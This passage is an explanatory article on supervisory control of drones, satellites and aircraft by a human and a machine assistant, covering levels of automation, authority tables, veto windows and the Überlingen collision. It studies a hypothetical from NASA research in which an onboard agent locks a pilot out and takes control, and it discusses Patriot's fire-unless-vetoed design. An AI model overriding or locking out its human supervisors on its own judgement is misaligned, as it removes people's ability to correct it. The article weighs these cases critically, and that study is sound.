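# Supervisory control of autonomous systems by a human and a machine assistant at one operator interface

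## What it means for a human and a machine assistant to supervise together

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals of an automated process, watches it and steps in from time to time instead of operating it by hand. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and refinery operators and satellite controllers do much the same. The system that carries out the work is the delegate. It may be physical, such as a group of drones, or software, such as an agent that writes code.

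In some cockpits and control rooms, a second machine, the assistant, helps the person supervise. It works at the same displays and controls as the person (together, the operator interface), where it might point out a fault, rearrange a screen or draft an order. The person and the assistant are both supervisors, and the delegate takes its orders from them.

The two machine roles are easy to confuse because nearly the same program could fill either. Route-planning software aboard a drone is part of the delegate. It becomes an assistant if it is moved to the operator's desk, given the purpose of the whole job, and allowed to raise problems without being asked.

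### Supervisory control and its five functions

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with office staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares the operator of an automated system to a manager who gives general directives. Staff members turn the directives into detailed actions, then summarize the detailed results for the manager. How involved the manager must be depends on how capable the staff are.

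In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop. It reads its sensors, acts, reads them again and corrects itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In a looser sense, the computer only translates, expanding one command into many small ones or condensing a mass of data into one picture, and need not check the result. Sheridan and Hennessy remark that the supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, since everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

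In an invented example, one operator at a ground station has four drones inspect a road bridge after a flood. The work objective, meaning the purpose of the whole job, is to photograph every pier, bearing and deck joint well enough for engineers to decide before dark whether the bridge can reopen. Each drone accepts tasks such as "photograph the upstream face of pier 3", plans its own path, holds steady in the wind and flies home when its battery falls to a set reserve. The drones take orders individually and do not negotiate with each other over who does what. A railway line runs under the east end of the bridge, and no drone may be near it when a train is due. The operator has a map, four camera pictures, a panel of battery and radio readings, and a task list. The assistant is a program on the same ground station, with a copy of the work objective. The four drones together are the delegate.

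Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which follow one another in a cycle:

- Plan. The supervisor sets subgoals under the given goal and decides what to leave to the computer. At the bridge, this means choosing which drone covers which piers, and in what order as the light goes.
- Teach. The supervisor puts the plan into the computer, here by entering a list of tasks for each drone. The 1984 report has "instruct" for this step; "teach" is the later word.
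- Monitor. The supervisor watches the automatic operation and makes small adjustments. The pictures from drone 2 are blurred, so the operator moves it a metre closer.
- Intervene. The supervisor breaks into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to handle a fault by hand. A train is running early, and the operator pulls drone 4 away from the line.
- Learn. The supervisor takes from experience whatever will improve the next plan, for instance that batteries drain faster on the windward side.

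The functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting affect each other almost immediately. After an intervention, the supervisor usually returns to teaching, but with a longer delay. What the supervisor learns informs planning only at long intervals.

Any of the five can overload one person. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. Their ideal system would give the supervisor only the information that suits the decision, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to failures and suggest courses of action, or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. They thought the computer would need a model of the process and of the operator's preferences and style of deciding to do this.

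That is close to what an assistant does. But their diagram puts the helpful computer between the supervisor and the machines that do the tasks, not beside the supervisor, and every order goes through it. The computer is also one more system to check. In discussing trust, they point out that an operator who doubts a system will spend time checking it, whether or not the doubt has any basis. At the bridge, the assistant raises the number of machines the operator might doubt from four to five.

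### A notation for who works with whom

In 2016 Schulte, Donath and Lange proposed a notation that has a place for a machine assistant beside the human supervisor. It comes from research on piloted aircraft and drones and consists of a few symbols and rules for joining them.

A work objective usually arrives from outside as an order. For example, an airline's dispatch office assigns a crew a flight, or the highways authority assigns the operator a bridge. The work system that carries out the order consists of workers and tools. A worker knows the work objective, takes the initiative in pursuing it and breaks it down into tasks. A tool, which can be anything from a hammer to an autopilot or a drone with a sophisticated planner aboard, performs a task only when a worker assigns it. At least one worker must be human, because by these definitions a system without a human has nobody to supply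 a purpose and is therefore only a tool.

Two kinds of relation connect the parts. In a hierarchical relation, one party gives tasks and the other carries them out. The worker always has this relation to the tools. In a cooperative relation (the original term is "heterarchical"), both parties pursue the same work objective on their own initiative. Software with some ability to perceive, plan and decide, which the notation calls a cognitive agent, can be placed among the tools, where it carries out the tasks it is given, or on the worker's side, where it cooperates with the human. The notation has no symbol for a machine that gives tasks to a person, and it does not allow a person to cooperate as an equal with an agent on the tools' side.

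The assistant, as the agent on the worker's side, may not define the work objective or even question it, and the human keeps the final say. At the bridge, the assistant can point out that drone 3 is about to photograph a pier that drone 1 has already covered, because that is a fact about how the tasks serve the objective. It cannot propose that the engineers make do with half the bridge. The restriction is harder to apply when parts of the objective conflict, as when the light is failing and the drones can no longer photograph "every pier" "before dark". Reporting the conflict seems to be within the assistant's role, and choosing between the two requirements is up to the operator, but a designer has to decide how strongly the assistant may word the report before it amounts to a recommendation.

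These pieces are enough to draw most existing arrangements. In the simplest, two people cooperate on the worker's side and use ordinary equipment without an agent, as the two pilots of an airliner do. In the next, a single human delegates to one agent among the tools, and the agent runs the equipment, which can reduce the crew by one. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* uses the notation for one such arrangement, in which a pilot assigns high-level tasks to an agent aboard a drone and the agent works out the steps.

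The human can also task several agents, each with its own vehicle, or the agents can form a team and divide a single task from the human among themselves. Each step lets one person direct more machinery but also gives that person more complicated automation to watch, and people are known to make a particular kind of error when they watch automation for long.

The fifth arrangement addresses this by moving the agent to the worker's side, where it helps the human use ordinary equipment, as an electronic co-pilot does in a cockpit. The sixth has agents on both sides. One human delegates to an agent among the tools, and a second agent helps the human delegate. The bridge inspection is an example of the sixth arrangement, with four agents on the tools' side instead of one.

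A diagram of this kind shows who pursues the objective and who only receives tasks, but not how much an assistant may do in pursuing it. The numbered scales known as levels of automation are one attempt to specify this.

### Why put machine intelligence on both sides

Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte, of the Munich University of the German Armed Forces, argued for the sixth arrangement before the notation existed. They call it dual-mode cognitive automation, where "dual" refers to the two places an agent can go. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs*, which concerns a lone pilot managing several combat drones, calls an agent among the tools a "supporting" unit and an agent next to the human an "operating" unit.

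Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2008), in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*, start their case from what they describe as a vicious circle, which runs roughly as follows. An operator hands over a large task to new automation and must then supervise a highly automated system. The system is complicated, and sooner or later the operator fails to supervise it properly. The usual remedy is to add more automation to the tools, which then take over still more of the work and leave the operator supervising an even more complicated system.

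Better tools cannot catch the operator's mistakes in assigning tasks. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs* notes that tools "do not know the overall mission objective" and only carry out the sub-tasks that the worker's side assigns. If the operator enters pier 3 twice and forgets pier 4, the drone will photograph pier 3 a second time. A more capable drone will take sharper photographs of pier 3, but it will have nothing to correct, because it is doing its task as ordered. The mistake comes to light only if a person or machine has the whole list of piers and compares it with the orders. Schulte and colleagues make the related point that the two parties' goals under supervision may differ or even be incompatible, whereas cooperation presupposes a common goal.

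One reply is to give the drones the full objective as well. But in this notation, a drone that knew the objective and acted on it unprompted would no longer count as a tool, so part of the argument is true by definition. Whether a separate assistant catches mistakes that a better-informed delegate would miss is a practical question that cannot be settled by definition. It is especially relevant to software agents, since a coding agent can easily be given the brief for a whole project along with its task.

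Schulte and colleagues firmly oppose letting the machine take over everything the human does, including choosing the objective. That would make it an autonomous system in their full sense of the word. They argue that a machine that sets its own objectives could do unforeseeable harm, and that a machine outside human authority is useless because it no longer serves anyone's work.

In 1994 Onken set two requirements for the assistant on the human's side, and Schulte and colleagues restate them. First, the assistant must interpret the situation for itself and do its best to ensure that the operator attends to the most urgent task. The second requirement is optional. If the assistant can reliably establish that the operator has too much to do, it should turn the situation into one that the operator can handle normally. Directing the operator's attention therefore comes before reducing the operator's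 work. When a train is early, the bridge assistant should first get the operator to look at drone 4. It should move drone 4 only if it can reliably judge that the operator is too busy.

An assistant can meet the first requirement without any power over the delegate. Schulte and colleagues compare this type to a harbour pilot, who advises a ship's captain into dock without steering the ship. At the other extreme, they allow for an assistant that takes over full authority if the human becomes incapacitated. This is hard to reconcile with the later rule that the human always has the final say, because an incapacitated human may be unable to make decisions. One way to resolve this is for the human to authorise the takeover beforehand. The authority then still comes from a person, but one who made the decision without knowing the circumstances.

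The Munich group's cockpit assistant for airline pilots, CASSY, flew in tests in 1994, and a military successor, CAMA, followed in the late 1990s. CAMA could analyse a tactical situation and replan a mission while adapting its dialogue with the pilot to the pilot's workload. Both show that such a system can work in a real aircraft, but they support the dual-mode idea as a whole less strongly. By the group's own account, neither follows the strict version of the design philosophy, which came later, and the newer work in the 2008 article is about drones cooperating with other drones. The vicious circle is best read as an experienced group's diagnosis, since the group did not measure it.

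### The associates

The idea of a machine colleague for an operator predates these prototypes and started in fighter aircraft. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA ran a programme called the Pilot's Associate from 1986 to 1992. Its software was to analyse the aircraft and its surroundings and give the pilot tactical recommendations in real time. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, put the first contracts in 1985, at about $40 million each for Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for helicopters with two pilots, cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries, costing at least $240 million in total. The idea also spread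 to satellite control. Neyland, Lizza and Merkel (1992), in *From pilot's associate to satellite controller's associate*, drew the parallel for jobs ranging from diagnosing faults to routine commanding, without proposing a particular design. Two research systems, *OFMspert* and *ALLY*, applied the idea to satellite ground control.

The designers chose the word "associate" after rejecting others, including "assistant". Miller and Dorneich explain that the designers wanted a name for a highly competent machine that shared the human's goals and had some authority to start things itself, and even to interrupt the human. The German researchers use "assistant system" for much the same relationship, and "assistant" is now the more familiar word.

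### Four degrees of sharing the interface

Miller and Dorneich also list what an associate might do once it has understood the situation. It could act on the aircraft's systems directly, change the operator's displays and controls, or recommend an action for the operator to take or authorise. All three require access to the operator's data. Counting that access, an assistant at a shared operator interface can have four degrees of involvement.

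At the lowest degree, the assistant reads the same data as the operator and can change nothing on the operator's screens. The bridge assistant would receive the battery levels, the camera pictures, the train times and a record of the operator's clicks, and would report through a separate channel, such as a headset. This is the harbour pilot's position. Its weakness, which goes unnoticed while the data are good, is that both supervisors receive the same errors, such as a wrong battery reading for drone 2.

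At the next degree, the assistant changes what the display shows. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the Cockpit Information Manager did this. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes how this component selected pages and symbols, removed clutter, placed windows, and panned and zoomed the map. At the bridge, the assistant might enlarge the picture from drone 4 and shrink the other three. The operator is then less likely to notice something odd in the picture from drone 1, so this degree can cause harm even though the assistant has sent no command to any drone.

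In the third degree, the assistant prepares commands for the human to send. For example, it works out a route that takes drone 4 clear of the railway and shows it on the screen with a button beside it. The command is not sent until the operator presses the button. How well this step guards against a bad route depends on whether the operator has looked at the route before pressing, and with a train two minutes away, they may well not have.

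At the fourth degree, the assistant sends commands itself. Drone 4 turns away from the line, and the operator learns of it from the map. This saves time but makes a command conflict possible, in which two supervisors give the delegate instructions it cannot follow together. For example, the operator might order drone 4 to hold still for a last photograph just as the assistant orders it home.

In the military programmes, an associate could operate communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons if the pilot permitted it. Miller and Dorneich contrast this with augmented cognition, a later line of research that used physiological sensors to detect when a person was overloaded and then almost always adjusted only the displays. They suggest, as a personal opinion, that this difference may be one reason why the associate programmes had to contend with wary, mistrustful pilots and paid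 so much attention to letting pilots authorise particular behaviours, usually on the ground before the mission. Christopher Miller had 17 years in the field and took part in most of the programmes, so his opinion is informed but not detached.

One assistant can hold different degrees of authority for different commands. The bridge assistant might start with the first three, so that it reads all the data, may rearrange the screens and may draft any order, but only the operator can send one. Letting it send a drone back to retake a blurred photograph would risk wasting a few minutes of battery. Letting it decide when the track is clear for a drone to cross would be more dangerous, because a mistake could put a drone in front of a train.

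## Deciding what each supervisor may do

An assistant's authority, meaning its permission to issue, change or veto a command, is easiest to settle for one kind of command at a time. For each kind, a designer has to decide separately what the assistant may do without the human and whose command the delegate obeys if the operator and the assistant both give one. One designer might let the assistant move drones freely but have any command from the operator cancel its orders. Another might let it do no more than stop a drone at the edge of the railway, but have that order override the operator's. Most published schemes for dividing authority cover what a machine may do alone but barely address whose order takes priority.

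### The ten levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, ranked the ways of splitting a decision between a human and a computer. In its usual form the scale has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
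6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

Under management by consent (level 5), the machine acts only after the human approves, whereas under management by exception (level 6) it acts unless the human objects in time. The two levels therefore differ when the operator does not respond. If the assistant has a plan to move drone 2 while the operator is on the phone to the highways authority, the drone stays where it is at level 5 but moves at level 6 when the time runs out. The scale does not specify how long that time is, so a veto period of two seconds and one of ten minutes both count as level 6.

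Having two supervisors adds a further difficulty, because "the computer" could now mean either of two machines. The bridge assistant might only suggest routes (level 4), while the drones adjust their own paths in the wind and report afterwards (level 7). An operator who accepts a suggested route may then see the drone fly a slightly different one. A single number cannot describe this arrangement, and no level covers a drone that receives two orders at once. This gap is common in research on human–machine teaming, which, as Palanque remarks in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, has mostly considered one automation with one operator.

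### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The bridge assistant might collect battery readings and predict which drone will run low first without asking, then suggest one route but send no commands. That is a high level for the first two stages, a middle level for the third and the lowest for the last.

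This improves on a single number, but it can overstate the human's control. If the assistant shows only the two drones it rates as urgent, even an operator with full authority over the action can choose only between those two.

A recent naval project at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, tried different levels for different stages. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) started from an eight-level NASA scale with four similar stages (observe, orient, decide, act) and named the levels. They then built two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In the "task delegation" interface, the automation proposed tasks and the human selected among them. In the "goal delegation" interface, the automation generated tasks and started the best one, and the human could step in only afterwards.

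Two naval experts worked through a scenario with rising time pressure and did not clearly prefer either option. Van Tuijn and colleagues therefore designed a mixture of the two. The automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself, then ranks possible actions for the human. It waits for the human before taking a safety-critical or escalatory action, but carries out routine manoeuvres to keep the boats apart without waiting. Two more experts assessed this design, and their preferred level of automation again depended on the stage and the situation. The opinions of four experts are a reasonable basis for a design, but they do not measure how well people perform with it. The researchers also acknowledge that operators may misunderstand who is in control when the execution mode can change.

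The four stages also assume one stream of work that leads to one action. In a command conflict there are two streams, so the drone receives two orders even if the operator and the assistant have each gone through all four stages properly.

### Generator, moderator and decider

Mary Cummings and Sylvain Bruni's human–automation collaboration taxonomy divides decision-making into three roles. The generator produces workable solutions. The moderator starts the process and keeps it moving by prompting for answers and watching the time. The decider makes the final choice and may hold a veto. The taxonomy scores each role from 2 (human alone) to −2 (automation alone), with 0 for an even balance.

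The scores come in the order moderator, generator, decider. A route planner scores (2, 1, 2) if the human picks every point while the software checks the fuel and warns about restricted zones. The Patriot missile defence system scores (−2, −2, 1) because it finds a target, chooses a response and gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto before it fires. Patriot has killed three NATO airmen by accident, because operators could not establish within the 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft. On the ten-level scale, Patriot is only a level 6 system, whereas the three scores show the problem, which was that the operator had a veto but no part in identifying the target and no control over the pace.

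Designers of a shared interface are more likely to overlook the moderator than any other role. An operator who is the decider has a choice if the bridge assistant raises a battery problem with 90 seconds left, but almost none if it raises the problem with 20 seconds left.

Cummings and Bruni tested the generator role with 20 US Navy personnel, who matched Tomahawk missiles to missions on three interfaces. The human moderated and decided on all three. On one interface the human did most of the matching, on another the human and the software shared it, and on the third the software led. Performance was significantly worse with the software-led interface than with either of the others, which did not differ significantly. This suggests that people do worse when a machine leads the search for solutions, even if they keep the final choice. But the software-led interface also replaced tables of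 raw data with graphics, so the generator role may not fully explain the result. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that trust and visual design probably contributed.

In this taxonomy, a veto blocks a solution before it is carried out, and the other party cannot reverse the veto. This definition suits a human and a computer producing one plan, but it does not cover a case where one supervisor sends a drone an order while the drone is already carrying out the other supervisor's opposite order.

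### Working agreements

Robert Gutzwiller, Douglas Lange and colleagues approached the problem through working agreements, in which the human operator decides in advance who does which task and under what conditions. The satellite-control assistant ALLY instead offered a menu from which the operator could hand over tasks as the need arose.

The setting was IMPACT, a US military project that aims to let a few people command several teams of air, ground and sea drones. Its assistant, the Task Manager, monitors data in the command centre, including chat messages, and detects when a task needs doing. It can then assign the task to a person, a machine or a mixed team. The working agreements set how much authority it has to make these assignments, and users can still change any assignment by hand. Human organisations have long had similar arrangements. For example, neighbouring air traffic control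 centres sign letters of agreement on how aircraft will pass from one to the other, so they don't have to negotiate over each flight.

The argument for such agreements is that the human and the assistant each have information that the other lacks. The assistant has sensor data and statistics on past performance, while the human knows, for example, that the engineers care most about pier 3. A written agreement lets the assistant use the human's knowledge when it later makes quick decisions. It also makes the assistant more predictable, which should help people trust it.

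The evidence for this is still limited. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, applied the idea to disaster response, where human–robot teams must keep changing who does what while respecting values such as safety and privacy. A thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, simulated a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent with 24 participants. It concludes that agreements tailoring the agent's notifications and behaviour to the user are likely to improve team performance on value-sensitive decisions. Thirteen of the participants were professional firefighters. The other eleven were specialists in human–agent teaming from TNO, who may be more ready than most people to work with such an agent.

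For the bridge, one clause of an agreement might read: "When a drone is low on battery, the assistant announces it and sends the drone home 60 seconds later unless the operator objects. If the way home crosses the railway, the assistant waits for approval." This clause specifies the party, the task, the condition and the time limit. If it left out the railway, the omission would be hard to notice until a drone flew over the line on its way home.

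The wording for approvals needs care. In the design by van Tuijn and colleagues, a mission planner can lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. In this mode, the system acts either after explicit approval or when a visible veto period expires. The second case is management by exception, although the mode's name suggests management by consent. An operator who relied on the name might expect an unanswered request to lapse, but the boat would act on it.

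### An authority table for the four drones

An authority table lists these decisions for each command. The one below is invented for the bridge inspection. The search area is the part of the bridge and riverbank that the drones examine for damage.

| Command | Who may propose it | Who may command it | Who may veto it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute a drone outside the railway zone | Operator or assistant | Operator; assistant after approval | Operator | None. Without approval, the drone keeps its route |
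| Return on low battery | Operator or assistant | Operator at once; assistant after the veto window | Operator | 60 seconds. Without a veto, the drone goes home |
| Land now | Operator or assistant | Operator at once; assistant at once if a motor has failed and an approved landing spot is within reach | Nobody, once the landing has begun | None |
| Change the search area | Operator; assistant only if every pier stays in the plan | Operator | Operator | None. Without an order, the area stays as it is |

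The assistant has the most authority where doing nothing is the most dangerous option. It has wide authority over a drone with a failed motor, for example, because the drone will come down anyway and the operator has already approved the places where it may land. It has the least authority over the search area, because changing that comes close to changing the work objective. It may still suggest changes, such as having drone 1 take over a stretch of riverbank from drone 3.

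The veto window for a low battery has to be calculated from the drone's remaining reserve and the operator's response time. Suppose drone 2 has 90 seconds of battery reserve left at its pier. After that, it has just enough charge to get home, and its built-in battery rule turns it round whatever anyone has ordered. Suppose also that the operator, who may be busy with another drone, needs up to 45 seconds to notice the assistant's message, check the battery panel and answer.

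The window must be longer than 45 seconds, or the operator may lose the veto before being able to use it. It must be shorter than 90 seconds, or the assistant's order will come too late to matter. With a response time H, a window W and a reserve R, the condition is H < W < R. A 60-second window meets this condition. The slowest answer arrives 15 seconds before the window closes, and if no answer comes, the drone turns for home with 90 − 60 = 30 seconds to spare.

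Those 30 seconds have to cover everything the calculation leaves out. If an order takes 5 seconds to reach the drone and take effect, 25 remain. A faulty battery reading is more serious. If the true reserve is only 50 seconds, the window closes 10 seconds after the drone should have left, and the built-in rule does not help because it relies on the same reading.

The operator's 45-second response time also depends on messages arriving one at a time. If drones 2 and 3 run low on battery together and the operator deals with them in turn, the second answer may take 90 seconds, and by then the second drone will have been flying home for 30 seconds. This does little harm, since a drone with a low battery should go home. But in a system like Patriot, where the machine fires if nobody answers, an operator who needs 45 seconds and has only 15 cannot in practice veto the decision to fire.

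### When both supervisors give an order

If the operator orders drone 4 to hold still and the assistant orders it home, the table does not yet determine what the drone does. The drone needs a precedence rule for conflicting orders, set before take-off.

The simplest rule is to obey the latest command. It does not require knowing who sent each command, but it means that accidents of timing can determine which one is followed. If the operator and the assistant send commands within a second of each other, a short radio delay can reverse the order in which they arrive. The assistant might also accidentally overrule the operator by repeating its command every few seconds.

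Another rule is to obey the operator whenever the two disagree. Each command must then identify its sender, and the system must tell the assistant when it has been overruled, so that it stops sending the order and planning as if the drone were on its way home. The IMPACT designers give the operator this priority through an override that sets aside any working agreement and leaves the assistant to carry out what the human assigns. They expected that knowing about the override might increase people's trust in the automation, but saw that it might also lead people to trust it too little.

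Switching authority also takes time. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that a machine deciding when to act, ask or hand over control must allow for slow responses and for actions already under way. If the operator cancels a drone's flight home when it is halfway across the river, the drone can hover or turn round, and the precedence rule should specify which.

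A rule can also rank orders by their content. At the bridge, an order to leave the railway zone could outrank an order to stay whenever a train is due, no matter who gave them. Aviation adopted a somewhat similar rule after a collision in which the rules had left precedence unclear.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The aircraft had been on crossing courses at the same altitude. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in 2004.

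Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

The controller ordered the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated the order to descend, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS gave its first instructions.

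Each order made sense on its own. The controller's order to descend would have moved the Tupolev away from a Boeing in level flight, and the TCAS order to climb would have moved it away from a descending Boeing. The aircraft were in danger because the Tupolev followed the controller while the Boeing followed TCAS. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions and did not know about the conflict.

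The investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed the order to descend against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the international and national regulations on TCAS and the instructions from its manufacturer and the airlines, which were incomplete and in places contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew's choice was less unreasonable than it looks in hindsight.

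In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets the rules of international flight, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once the crew reports that it is following TCAS.

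The parallel with the bridge is imperfect, because TCAS was not the controller's assistant and the two orders went to a human crew that could use its own judgement. A drone with no precedence rule is less able to handle conflicting orders than the Tupolev crew was, because it cannot consider why its two supervisors disagree. The new rule also gives the machine precedence over the controller only when a collision may be seconds away. In that situation, the TCAS units have current information from both aircraft and have coordinated their instructions, while the controller has to talk to the crew by radio.

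### Does the human always have the final say?

Schulte, Donath and Lange's notation includes the principle that the human keeps the final say over the assistant. The TCAS rule is hard to reconcile with this. A human may also be late, absent or wrong, and each case poses a different problem for the principle.

A human supervisor who responds too late has formal authority over a decision but cannot affect it. Mirsky and colleagues note that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. One response is to set a default that is safe if the person does not answer, as the low-battery rule does. But some commands have no safe default. If Patriot holds its fire while the operator thinks, it may spare a friendly aircraft or let a real missile through. Somebody has to decide beforehand which mistake is worse, and the operator on duty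 may have had no part in that decision.

When the human is absent, the usual argument is that a person can exercise control in advance. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, list four reasons why real-time control may be impossible: the radio link fails, the mission requires radio silence, events move too fast, or there are too many machines. They argue that a person who gave precise instructions beforehand can still be in control if that person correctly foresaw the situation in which the machine would act.

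One example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it without further human involvement. The time limit means the human has to predict only two hours ahead, and the designers did not intend the weapon for unpredictable places such as cities. In another example, a person sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings, and the drone meets an unexpected funeral procession. The person may then have lost control, even though the drone is following its instructions exactly.

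Without this condition, the reply would be empty. Almost anything a machine does can be traced back to some human decision, even if only the decision to switch it on, so the human would have the final say by definition. For example, a drone that loses its link at the bridge is, by this standard, under human control while it flies home along a route that the operator has checked. It is no longer under control in the same sense if it reaches an approved landing spot where a family is standing.

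The hardest case is a human who is present and acts in time, but acts wrongly. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues at NASA, describes a hypothetical example. An airliner with a single pilot is on its final approach to Washington when the pilot switches off the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds' flight away. The onboard agent alerts the pilot and the airline's dispatcher on the ground, and an air traffic controller tells the pilot to correct the course. The agent calculates the point of no return and warns that it will lock the pilot out. When the pilot does nothing, the agent takes over and turns the aircraft back. In the scenario, the dispatcher could return control to the pilot but does not.

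A human, the dispatcher, still has the final say in this design, as a defender of the principle can reply. But the veto-window arithmetic applies to dispatchers too. This one may be following many flights and has less than half a minute to establish whether the pilot is ill, is hostile or has a good reason to turn. If the agent has misread the situation, it will have locked out the only person aboard who could correct it. Shively and colleagues found that their diagrams, which are based on the same notation, barely showed such a large transfer of power, and concluded that diagrams of this kind may need to show authority explicitly.

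These cases justify narrow exceptions that people agree on in advance, as with TCAS, but not a general right for an assistant to overrule people who seem to be wrong, because the assistant may be wrong about that too. The principle then holds firmly for the work objective and the rules that divide authority, and less firmly for individual commands.

Suppose the bridge operator orders drone 4 across the track when a train is two minutes away. If only the drone were at risk, the assistant should warn the operator and then let the order stand. But there are people on the train, and the railway company has never given the operator authority over their safety. A rule that the operator cannot cancel alone could keep every drone off the line when a train is due. The railway's decision would then override the operator's, and the assistant would only be enforcing it.

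## Giving supervisory tasks to the assistant on request

An authority table specifies which commands an assistant may send, but not how an operator hands over a task during a busy shift or how the assistant can tell what the operator is doing. From the mid-1980s, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on both problems for satellite ground control. Its reports describe first a model of the operator's job, then a program called OFMspert that interpreted the operator's actions, and finally an experiment that compared the finished assistant, ALLY, with a human one. ALLY looked for faults without being asked, but changed the supervised system only when the operator told it to.

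### The simulated control centre

The setting was the Multisatellite Operations Control Center at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, whose operators looked after the ground equipment that received data from satellites. The team's simulation of the centre, described in *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990), covered 16 satellites and the Space Shuttle. It copied the operators' screens closely but used an automatic scheduler for the routine work, whereas staff at Goddard still worked largely by hand.

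A contact with a satellite lasted about ten minutes. The satellite's data travelled over communication lines and through a chain of computers and recorders to the room where its controllers sat. The scheduler assembled a chain for each contact, and the centre could serve five satellites at once. Here the scheduler and its equipment are the delegate. They are simpler than a drone because the scheduler followed a timetable and could not depart from it.

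The timetable was sometimes twelve hours old and did not account for equipment that had since broken down or that the operator had lent to another satellite. The operator therefore had to repair a chain when the scheduler found a component missing. The operator also had to answer requests for unscheduled contacts, build the chains for them by hand, and dismantle those chains afterwards. Dismantling a chain looked trivial but had the highest priority, because no other satellite could use the equipment until it was done.

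Throughout, the operator watched the data for signs of trouble, which was the most demanding part of the work. A software fault showed only in the figures: no data, half the usual amount or three times the usual number of errors. The figures were in an awkward format and spread over several display pages. *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) reports an earlier experiment in which operators with the standard keyboard interface took 312 seconds on average, about half of a contact, to detect that a data stream had stopped.

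### A model of the operator's job

The operator function model describes this job at four levels. Functions, such as controlling the current missions, divide into subfunctions, then tasks, then single actions, which may be physical (typing a command) or mental (comparing two figures). For example, a request for an unscheduled contact starts a function in which the operator checks that the centre has room for another satellite, looks up what equipment that satellite needs, finds free machines, answers the request and builds the chain.

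Unlike an ordinary checklist, the model allows several activities at once, because an operator may be tracing a fault in one chain while a request about another satellite waits. Events start and stop the activities; for example, replacing a recorder starts when the recorder fails and ends when the operator installs a spare. The model is a network of finite-state automata, which are simple machines that change state when a specified event occurs. For any situation, it gives a set of reasonable activities instead of a single next step.

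A tutoring program from the same group taught trainees one task at a time, and its results suggest why the overlap between activities matters. After about five hours, the trainees did no better than people who had only practised on the simulator for the same time, and they did worse on some measures. Mitchell suspected that the lessons had weakened their ability to handle several tasks at once, though five hours may also have been too short for a tutor to help.

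The operator function model is prescriptive, meaning that it describes what a competent operator should attend to. A program that relies on it cannot interpret sensible behaviour that the model leaves out. The most important omission was looking ahead. Operators often leaf through schedules to see what is coming. The model's top-level diagram has a function for this, but the team did not build it into OFMspert because it was harder to break down into definite tasks.

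### How OFMspert infers intent

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to do from their actions and the state of the system. OFMspert does this on a "blackboard", a data structure on which different parts of a program post and revise information. When something happens in the control centre, OFMspert posts the functions, subfunctions and tasks that the model prescribes for it. When the operator gives a command or opens a display, OFMspert posts that action at the bottom of the blackboard and links it to every posted task it could serve.

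Mitchell's 1989 report includes a worked example with two satellites, PM and GEO. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

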